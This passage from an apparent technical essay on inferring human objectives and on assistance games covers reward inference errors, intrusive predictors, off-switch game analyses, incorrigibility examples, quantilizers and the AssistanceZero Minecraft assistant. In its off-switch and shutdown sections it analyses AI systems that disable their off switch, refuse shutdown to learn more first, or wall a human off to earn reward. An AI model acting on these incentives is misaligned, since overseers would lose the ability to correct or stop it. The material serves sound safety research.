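$$910-90\times\frac{0.90}{1-0.90}=100$$

An assistant that used this reward function with her own discount factor might put her in the garden and keep her there. A larger potential would increase the error.

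Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred objective with a STARC distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the discount factor the observer assumes differs at all from the agent's, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate call very large. The same holds for small errors about how the environment works. Published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to get a person's discount factor exactly right.

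Small errors in the observed policy can matter just as much. Consider two Boltzmann agents with $\beta=1$, one that values an apple at 0.01 more than a pear and one with the opposite preference. The first chooses the apple 50.25 per cent of the time and the second 49.75 per cent, so an observer would need a very long record of their choices to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that no behaviour model in which policies vary continuously with rewards can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy may be slightly wrong.

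These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. An algorithm that prefers simple reward functions would tend to leave out the garden term, and the discount problem disappears if designers know, for instance, that only one transition carries reward. But they would need to know this about the person's objective in advance.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward function by parameters $\theta$ and ask how far the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ can be from the true ones, $\theta^*$, when the observer's behaviour model is slightly wrong.

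Hong and colleagues first show that, in any environment with continuous actions and for any set of observations, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, yet who causes a squared error of more than half the maximum. This demonstrator departs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to record. For example, a driver might steer almost exactly as the model predicts, except for a fondness for turning the wheel by 31.4159 degrees, and the observer might have recorded only that turn. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

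They then rule it out with an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as a reward parameter increases cannot become more likely again as it increases further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. With this assumption, the expected error has a linear bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

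$D$ is the average divergence between the person's true behaviour and the model's prediction, over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the parameters. Halving $D$ halves the bound, so a more accurate model of the person would yield better inferences. However, Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

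In the experiments, the inferred reward generally became more accurate as the model of behaviour did. The simulated agents were short-sighted or overestimated their control over a slippery grid. Ten people also played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and a network was trained to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where the pad was, and its error shrank as its model of the players moved closer to that network.

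Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They add that it is unclear when log-concavity holds, and that two reward functions separated by a small distance do not necessarily lead to similar behaviour.

The first objection explains most of the disagreement. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer was missing one number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. Such an observer can't mistakenly infer a reward for staying in the garden, because its list of possible objectives doesn't include one. The optimistic result applies to a robot that only needs to know where someone wants to land, but nobody can safely write such a short list for a system that has to learn what someone wants from life.

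### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Chan and colleagues also found that an agent with a known bias can reveal more about its objective than a rational one. In one of their examples, a rational driver behind slower traffic does the same thing whether she cares a lot or a little about speed, so her driving doesn't show how much she cares. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if she cares a lot about speed, but stays in her lane if she cares little. An observer who knows that she is short-sighted can therefore infer her preference from her driving.

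The experiments used small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, and the observer was given the correct behaviour model each time. With 30 steps of behaviour, every kind except loss aversion let the observer infer the reward function better than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength, and moderately strong optimism worked best.

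Rational agents with different objectives often choose the same best action, which hides the difference. A bias can make their choices diverge. Noise also helps, because an agent that occasionally takes its second choice reveals which option is second. At extreme settings, though, many biases made inference worse than for a rational agent.

The difficulty with the smoker is that an observer doesn't know exactly how addiction affects people's choices. If the observer did know, her relapses could be good evidence of what she wants, even if she is irrational.

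### What labelled training agents change

A labelled training set provides the missing knowledge about the planner. Supervised Reward Inference used one to train a model to interpret an arm that always reached for the mirror image of its goal. Similarly, if every training agent that walks to apples is labelled as liking them, nothing in the training data would lead the predictor to infer that a person walking to an apple hates apples.

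The labels therefore resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but only for the training agents. Using the predictor on anyone else means assuming that their objectives and behaviour are connected in the same way.

To prepare a predictor for the smoker, designers would have to build simulated agents that smoke and complain. Suppose they build 1,000 that all behave alike, and label 950 as wanting to smoke and 50 as wanting to quit. A well-trained predictor would then give a 5 per cent probability that the smoker wants to quit. If the designers had built 500 of each, the predictor would give a probability of 50 per cent for the same behaviour. Training on more agents in the same proportions would not show which proportion is right for people.

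The training set thus encodes a normative assumption. Putting the assumption in data lets designers include many planners instead of committing to one, and a predictor trained on both kinds of smoker can give an uncertain answer. But the assumption is also harder to notice, because the predictor can learn that "most people who complain about smoking want to smoke" without anyone writing it down.

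The commenter who raised the example suggested that to interpret people as they wish to be interpreted, an AI may need to read their books and articles. These would be much better evidence than a record of cigarette purchases. But writing is also behaviour, and the AI would still need some account of when people mean what they write.

### Agents that are still learning

Most of this work assumes that the person's way of acting stays the same while the observer watches. But someone new to a task explores, makes mistakes and improves. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found evidence that ignoring this learning can lead to poor inferences, and suggested that it matters most when the person is in an unfamiliar environment.

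*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what a predictor can guarantee in this situation. At each step, the learner chooses an action and receives a reward. The predictor sees the action but not the reward, and updates its guess about the reward function. One of the paper's examples is a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which films she likes.

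They consider two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner eventually does almost as well per step as if it had known the best action from the start. If $a^*$ is the best action and $a_t$ is the action the learner takes at step $t$, its total shortfall after $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(a^*)-R(a_t)\big)\;\le\;f(T)$$

where $f(T)/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The other kind is a Boltzmann learner, which chooses according to its current estimate of the rewards. Its estimates approach the true values over time.

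With a no-regret learner, a simple predictor can find the best action by guessing that the learner's most recent action is the one that gives it the highest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these guesses loses at most $1+f(T)$ in total, where $f(T)$ is the bound on the learner's own loss. In an environment with several states, the predictor applies the same rule in each state, and the extra loss is at most one point per state.

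But the predictor cannot recover the rest of the reward function. A person who watches only thrillers may love them and dislike everything else, or she may enjoy all films equally and have no reason to switch. A no-regret learner could behave this way in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any prediction method, there is a case in which the average error never shrinks, however long the predictor watches. This matters once the service runs out of thrillers and has to recommend something else.

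A Boltzmann learner reveals more, because it keeps choosing its less preferred options now and then. The predictor counts how often the learner has chosen each action, takes the logarithm of each frequency, subtracts the average of these logarithms and divides by $\beta$. Suppose a viewer tries 10 thrillers, 10 comedies and 10 documentaries, and then settles into watching 70 per cent thrillers, 20 per cent comedies and 10 per cent documentaries. With $\beta=1$, the predictor's estimates would develop like this:

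| Films watched | Thrillers | Comedies | Documentaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.51 | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| 300 | 0.94 | −0.20 | −0.74 |
| True values | 1.07 | −0.19 | −0.88 |

The learner's early exploration makes her preferences look weaker than they are, but this effect fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error goes to zero if the learner improves quickly enough, and they extend the result to environments with several states by giving more weight to states the learner visits often. The bound is loose when the learner rarely takes some action, because the predictor then has little evidence about that action. The predictor must also know $\beta$ and fix the sum of the rewards, since adding a constant to all of them wouldn't change the learner's choices.

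Hong and colleagues tested a related case by using Lunar Lander players at different stages of training as demonstrators. With less training, the players' behaviour differed more from the near-optimal model and the error in the inferred landing position increased, both gradually.

Both of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumptions require the learner to eventually act mostly on its true objective. This is reasonable for someone choosing films. Neither assumption holds for a smoker who wants to quit but never does, because she falls further short of her objective every day, so the guarantees based on them don't cover her. The predictor that relies on her most recent action would infer every day that she wants to smoke.

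## Rewarding the predictor for serving the other agent

A system can know exactly what someone wants and still ignore it or use it against her. Aiyen's post therefore gives the predictor an assistance reward as well as a prediction loss. How much the assistance reward matters depends on whether the predictor only reads records of behaviour or also acts among the agents it studies.

### Passive and acting predictors

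ToMnet and Supervised Reward Inference were passive. Researchers recorded the behaviour first, and training then adjusted the networks' weights $\theta$ on that fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(B,R)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(B),R)\big]$$

The only way to lower this loss is to read the same records better. An agent that shares a room with its target is in a different position, because its own policy $\pi$ affects what behaviour it gets to see. If designers reward it for accurate predictions, it solves

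$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(B,R)\sim\pi}\big[-\ell(f(B),R)\big]$$

and it can raise its score by changing the evidence.

For the agent that wants an apple or a pear, watching one walk leaves an expected log loss of 0.325 nats. Suppose that snatching a fruit away and seeing whether the agent chases it reveals its preference 99 per cent of the time. The expected loss then falls to 0.056 nats, so a predictor rewarded only for accuracy will snatch the fruit. If its task is to forecast the agent's next move, it can do even better by locking the agent in a cupboard, where every move is easy to forecast. Scoring the prediction against the baseline objective removes the incentive to lock the agent up, but the predictor still has an incentive to snatch the fruit.

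Aiyen's example of such intrusion was dissecting brains. A commenter called rvnnt worried instead that an AI trying very hard to predict a person would simulate her in all kinds of situations, most of them horrible for her. rvnnt suggested that people tend to overlook this because they picture situations like those they have lived through, and they have spent their lives steering towards pleasant ones. If the simulated people were detailed enough to suffer, the AI would do great harm even if it never touched a real person.

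Gradient descent on fixed records never rewards a network for dissecting a brain, but it might reward a very large network for simulating people internally if that improved its predictions. So rvnnt's worry also applies to some extent to passive predictors.

Bengio and colleagues propose building only the passive kind. They argue that an AI needs three things to be dangerous in the way they fear: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has no goals and outputs only the probability that an answer to a question is true. Each question has exactly one correct probability given what the system has learned about the world, so a system trained to give that probability can't pick an answer for its effects. Forecasts can still influence events, as when a predicted election result changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have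 the system forecast events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist.

They acknowledge that a trained network only approximates the correct probability, and that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do next and carrying out the answers. Their defence is to use the same system as a guardrail that blocks any answer or action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail averages over every plausible reading of its instructions, so it can reject a plan that is dangerous under only some of those readings.

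A predictor of objectives could work this way by estimating how a person would rate a plan that someone else proposed. That removes the incentive to snatch fruit. But somebody still has to decide how to use the estimates, and if an AI decides, its designers have to choose its reward.

### A weight on each score

Aiyen's predictor does act, so the assistance reward has to restrain it. If $U_0$ is the target agent's baseline objective and $\lambda$ is the weight on prediction, the two scores combine into

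$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(1-\lambda)\,U_0-\lambda\,\ell\big]$$

Suppose an intrusive test lowers the prediction loss by $g$ and costs the target agent $h$, after allowing for any better help that the information makes possible. The predictor gains by carrying out the test whenever

$$h<\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,g$$

Snatching the fruit lowers the loss by 0.269 nats. With equal weights, the predictor will snatch the fruit whenever the net harm is below 0.269, on a scale where getting the right fruit is worth 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, the limit is 0.03.

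When Aiyen pointed to the assistance reward, rvnnt replied that it wasn't enough, because a powerful AI with any direct incentive to predict people would still devote some of its resources to predicting them, at their expense. The inequality supports this, since the limit on $h$ is above zero for every positive $\lambda$.

How serious the harm is depends on how much there is to gain. The loss for a single objective can't fall below zero, so a small enough $\lambda$ keeps the harm small. This no longer holds if the reward covers predictions about many people. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01, and an experiment on one person lowers the loss by 0.01 nats for each of a million others. The total gain is 10,000 nats, which would outweigh a net harm of up to 101 to the person in the experiment. Dissecting a few brains to understand everyone else's involves the same trade-off.

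The formula also counts only harms that matter to the target agent. If an XLand player's goal is to have the yellow sphere on the red floor, its utility doesn't fall when the predictor torments a simulated copy of a person, so training with such players would never penalise the predictor for doing this.

The simplest fix is to set $\lambda$ to zero in the reward for acting. This agrees with rvnnt's view that an AI should predict people only as a means of serving them. The predictor would still seek information, but only when the benefit to the target agent outweighed the harm of getting it. For instance, knowing the preferred fruit for certain raises the expected value of a delivery from 0.9 to 1, so the predictor would accept at most 0.1 of harm to find out. Designers could still use the prediction loss to train a network that the acting system consults, as long as the acting system gets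 no reward when this loss falls.

Another fix is to rank the two scores instead of weighting them, so that the prediction score matters only when two plans serve the target agent equally well. This kind of objective is called *lexicographic* because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI systems need lexicographic objectives, although it addresses shutdown rather than rewards for prediction.

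When the other agent is a person, nobody can calculate $U_0$, so the system has to rely on its own estimate. How it responds when the person objects therefore matters a great deal.

### The stop button

Aiyen's example is a tea-making robot with a stop button. As with any off switch, a hand-written reward gives the robot a reason either to press the button or to keep people away from it. Aiyen argued that a robot scored by the person's values would do neither, because the person wants tea without a fight and would rate a robot that lets itself be stopped above one that resists.

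This argument assumes that the robot already knows how she would rate these things. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is unsure of its plan's value to the human, $U$. The robot wants to maximise $U$, but only the human knows what it is. The robot can carry out the plan at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can *defer*, which means proposing the plan and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

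Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth $0.7-0.6=0.1$. A faultless human would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.7. A human who makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time stops some good plans and allows some bad ones, and deferring to her is worth

$$0.7\times0.9\times1+0.3\times0.1\times(-2)=0.57$$

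The robot should defer in either case. The table repeats the calculation for a robot that is more confident in its plan.

| Confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a faultless human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.845 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.889 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, deferring to a faultless human is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The proof requires the human's decision to depend on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and could do at least as well by deciding for itself.

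With the fallible human, deferring becomes the worse choice for the robot once its confidence exceeds about 94.7 per cent. At 99 per cent, the robot loses 0.081 by deferring, and it would keep its off switch only if the human made fewer than about 2 mistakes in 100. Training the predictor to infer objectives more accurately will tend to raise its confidence, so successful training can remove its reason to defer.

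A robot should sometimes override a person's objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a robot whose confidence is misplaced would also override the person, even though the objection may be the only remaining sign that something is wrong.

The 10 per cent error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from deferring is

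$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H'(U)\big]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows a plan of value $U$, and $\pi_H'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises as the plan gets better. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure of the plan's value and the human's decisions respond sharply to it. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions did not depend on $U$.

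In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Increasing $\sigma^2$ beyond what the evidence warranted strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, however, that a robot facing a human of limited rationality will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences. A predictor trained on squared error outputs a single best guess, so it does not give the acting system this uncertainty.

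### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem also assumes that the robot's beliefs about people are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which they may not be. (CIRL is an older name for assistance games.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and advises the robot. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. If so, the robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because both values are above 1. This loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game overall, which is more than the human can gain from the other games.

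Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty robot has no more reason to follow it than any other advice. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The game is then worth 0.9 points on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify its code and that would work even if the prior and the reward model were wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thought such a system was feasible within an assistance game but did not build one.

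In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) finds that even a correctly programmed robot may not defer. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. This advantage disappears if more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading. Her answers could mislead Rob because he mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

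Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, because information can't hurt an agent like this one. But at an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. So an agent that is willing to listen to people won't necessarily defer to them. Neth adds that some agents would prefer not even to listen, including those that give extra weight to the worst outcome and those that aren't certain they will update their beliefs correctly.

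One reply is that a robot shouldn't always obey someone who makes mistakes. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell showed that a robot can serve an imperfectly rational human better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior about what people want. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify a reward correctly, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

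Under Aiyen's proposal, the prior comes from the training agents. Suppose nearly all of them welcome the kind of plan that Rob is considering. The predictor will assign a very high probability to Alice welcoming it too, and will treat her refusal as a probable mistake. The designers' choice of training agents would therefore influence whether the robot listens to her, even if they wrote no rule about off switches.

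Guarantees of deference therefore require strict conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves one for assistance games, assuming among other things that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the human has observed. The second condition would fail if a person smelled gas in another room and shouted for the robot to stop, because the robot wouldn't know what the person had smelled.

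### Finding out first and then refusing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a robot has a third option besides acting now or being switched off. It can refuse to be switched off, learn whatever it still needs to know about people, and then act. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that has mistakenly learned to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour seems to give it a reason to keep people in charge, but it no longer needs them once it has asked and learned that the answer is red.

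Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same weakness. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about $U$ that way and then decide whether to act. In the example with 70 per cent confidence, a robot that could find out the plan's true value without the human would expect a payoff of 0.7, compared with 0.57 from deferring to the fallible human.

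Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied that an AI that searches for human values is still an advance. He argued that writing down a procedure for finding square roots is much easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number, and that nobody would say the procedure merely moves the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress towards an AI that never needs correcting, but answered that if the procedure learns the wrong objective, it does nothing to make the AI accept correction. Russell also maintained that the AI would let itself be switched off for the reasons in the original paper, because it starts with weak beliefs and only gradually becomes more certain.

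The gradual learning that Russell describes would protect people for as long as the AI remained unsure of the objective. After that, their safety depends on whether it has learned the right one. If it has, its refusal to be switched off may do no harm, as with the toddler's car. But if its behaviour model was wrong, further evidence can make it more confident in the wrong objective, just as it made a Boltzmann observer more confident that the smoker was happy smoking.

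Other approaches to shutdown don't depend on uncertainty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes making an agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its reward, and building agents that behave as if shutdown will never happen. Carey tested a simple version of indifference, which gives the robot whatever reward it would have received by continuing. It failed when the robot could gain even slightly by avoiding the button.

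There are also proofs that the problem is hard in general. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even to their own detriment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five usual criteria for accepting correction across all environments in which it can shut down or tamper with its own reward. This result counts against relying on $J$ alone, whatever the value of $\lambda$, because $J$ adds everything into one reward.

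### Quantilizers

Aiyen's post also suggests optimizing the predicted objective less strongly. A *quantilizer* chooses at random among plans that score well rather than searching for the best one, in the hope that most of those plans are good even if the highest score is an error.

The designers first pick a *base distribution* $\gamma$, which gives each plan $a$ a probability, for example how often people would choose it in the same situation. They also pick a fraction $q$. The quantilizer ranks the plans by predicted value, keeps those that make up the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and draws one of them in proportion to its original probability. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that it chooses plan $a$, then

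$$Q(a)\le\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

With $q$ at 1 per cent, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was before. The same is true of expected harm. If $c(a)\ge0$ is the harm that plan $a$ would do, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

The designers don't need to know $c$ for this to hold. They only need a base distribution that rarely does serious harm.

In the earlier environment with 10,000 states, one state is worth −10 but has a predicted reward of +10. Suppose the other predictions are correct and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the base distribution picks every state equally often.

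| Fraction $q$ | Chance of choosing the bad state | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (random choice) | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 10% | −0.10 |
| 0.01% (always the top prediction) | 100% | −10 |

A quantilizer with $q$ at 10 per cent gets nearly all of the available reward, even though its predictions contain an error that ruins a maximiser. But the best $q$ depends on how many such errors there are and how bad they are, which the designers don't know. (Best-of-$N$ sampling from a language model has a similar limit, since it makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely.)

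The same bound applies to disabling the off switch. If people in the robot's position would disable it once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 per cent would do so at most once in 1,000. This protection doesn't depend on the predictor being uncertain.

However, a quantilizer also limits how often the system finds an excellent plan. If people would think of a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would propose it at most once in 10,000. Lowering $q$ makes the cure more likely but loosens the bound on harm by the same factor. The bound also covers only one draw, so a system that makes 100 separate choices, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Designers can avoid this by having the system draw a whole long-term plan at once, but they then need a base distribution over long-term plans.

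Aiyen recognised that quantilizers might give up too much value or pick a catastrophic plan anyway, and hoped someone would find a better way to act on an imperfect objective. Aiyen also worried that a quantilizer might turn itself into a maximiser. Building a maximiser could score very well under the predicted objective. The bound makes such plans unlikely only if they are already rare in the base distribution.

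## Assistants trained to infer a hidden goal while helping

In an assistance game, the acting system gets no reward for accurate predictions, which is the same as setting $\lambda$ to zero in the combined score. For years, researchers could solve these games only when there were just a few possible goals.

### The formal game

In an assistance game, a human $\mathbf{H}$ and an assistant $\mathbf{R}$ act in the same environment. The game has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, an action set for each player, $\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{H}}$ and $\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{R}}$, and a set $\Theta$ of possible *reward parameters*. Each game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter $\theta$, which encodes the goal of that game. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players choose an action, both receive the same reward $r_t=R(s_t,a^{\mathbf{H}}_t,a^{\mathbf{R}}_t;\theta)$,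 and the environment moves to a new state.

The human's policy $\pi_{\mathbf{H}}(a^{\mathbf{H}}\mid s,\theta)$ can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy $\pi_{\mathbf{R}}(a^{\mathbf{R}}\mid h_t)$ depends only on the history $h_t$, a record of all states and actions so far. The history contains no rewards, since these would give away $\theta$. Together the players try to maximise their expected shared return over $T$ steps:

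$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\big]$$

An assistant policy that maximises $J$ for a given human policy is a *best response* to that policy. Finding one requires planning several steps ahead while unsure of the goal, and computing one exactly is feasible only in small or specially structured games.

The human may be learning too, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which both players improve over $T$ repeated games. Their total shortfall, measured against $1-1/e$ of the best possible return, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per game falls about tenfold over 10,000 games. A pair could meet this guarantee and still earn only about 63 per cent of the best possible return.

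### Games with a few goals

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) is an early example. In each ten-step game, two simulated agents move around a 5-by-5 grid containing ten objects of two kinds. Only one agent, the *principal*, knows which kind to collect. Both agents receive 1 point whenever either picks up a correct object and lose 1 point whenever either picks up a wrong one.

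Woodward and colleagues trained the two agents together by *Q-learning*, in which a network $Q$ estimates the future reward of each action. Each agent's loss is the squared error

$$\Big(r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(h_{t+1},a')-Q(h_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

with $h_t$ standing for what that agent has observed so far. No term rewards the assistant for naming the right kind of object. It learned to infer the kind anyway, because that was how it could earn points. The pair scored 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 when the assistant also knew the goal. An assistant without memory never collected anything. When each of the principal's moves cost 0.4 points, the principal mostly stood still after showing what it wanted, and the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points.

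In another version, the agents could see only neighbouring squares, and the assistant knew the goal in half of the games. When it didn't know, it moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then took a step towards the object if it was worth collecting. These moves worked as a question and an answer, although the agents had no language.

Ten people then took the principal's place in a version that used images, playing 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 with help and 3.8 alone. In 12 per cent of the assisted games, the assistant collected only the wrong kind of object. Excluding those games, the assisted average was 4.7, about the same as for two trained agents, so the assistant's problem was misreading people rather than working alongside them. Woodward and colleagues blame conventions that the agents developed during joint training, which a newcomer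 has no way of knowing. In one experiment, for instance, a pair always made its first move in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs.

Exact inference is an alternative when there are few possible goals. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023) used Bayes' rule to infer which of four gems a human and a robot were trying to reach. The researchers supplied a planner that predicts the team's moves for each gem, and the language model GPT-3 estimated how likely each instruction was. The resulting probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with human observers' judgements. The method required no training on agents with known goals, but it has to run the planner for every possible goal.

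How much an action reveals also depends on whether the person is trying to be understood. Suppose someone wants either a red tower or a red and blue one, with equal probability. For the two-coloured tower, she could just as well start with either colour. She places a red block. An observer who assumes she cares only about building gives the red tower a probability of

$$\frac{1\times0.5}{1\times0.5+0.5\times0.5}=\frac{2}{3}$$

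If she is also trying to show what she wants, she would have started the two-coloured tower with blue, so picking up a red block rules out that tower. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which this reasoning always reveals the goal in a single step and makes the game solvable. They show that standard inference, which ignores the person's wish to be understood, cannot exceed a certain level of performance in these games. The same reasoning would backfire with a person who wasn't trying to communicate and just happened to pick up a red block.

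### A game with $10^{400}$ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a simplified Minecraft. The world is an 11-by-10-by-10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the blueprint of a house, which is $\theta$. Each player can move, place a block or break one. There are over 20,000 possible actions, but only a small share are valid at any moment.

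If $d(s,\theta)$ is the smallest number of blocks the players must place or break to turn the current state into the house, the reward for moving to state $s'$ is

$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, whoever places it. Some ways of helping, such as digging out a foundation once the human has marked its outline, require little knowledge of the house, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

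Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. A fixed network trained to imitate real players stood in for the human. The assistant hardly helped. An untrained assistant gets most blocks wrong, and if it gets one in ten right, it loses an average of 0.8 points per block, while doing nothing loses none. The assistant therefore learned to stop building before it had learned to infer what to build. The shared reward also varies with the human's actions, which makes it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions were useful.

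Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, as did adding a loss for placing the wrong type of block where the house needed one.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human's place and break actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
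| The same, with the block-type loss | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

These are averages over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. If a house needs 100 blocks, the shared reward gives the assistant equal credit for every correct block, whoever places it. When only its own blocks count, each block the human places is a point the assistant can no longer earn, so it has a reason to wall her off and build the house itself. The change made training easier by removing the reward the assistant received for the human's work.

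### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that plays Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires knowing what happens after each move and how good the result is. In the Minecraft game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero predicts the human's actions and the reward.

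A single network with memory reads the history and has four outputs, or *heads*. The *policy head* $\pi^\phi$ gives a probability to each of the assistant's actions, and the *value head* $\hat V^\phi$ estimates the future return. The *reward parameter head* gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house. The *human action head* predicts what the human will do next. With $\phi$ as the network's weights, the loss over a stretch of $n$ steps is

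$$\begin{aligned}
L(\phi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[&\lambda_{\text{policy}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}}\,\|\,\pi^\phi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)+\lambda_{\text{value}}\big(\hat V^\phi(h_t)-G_t\big)^2\\
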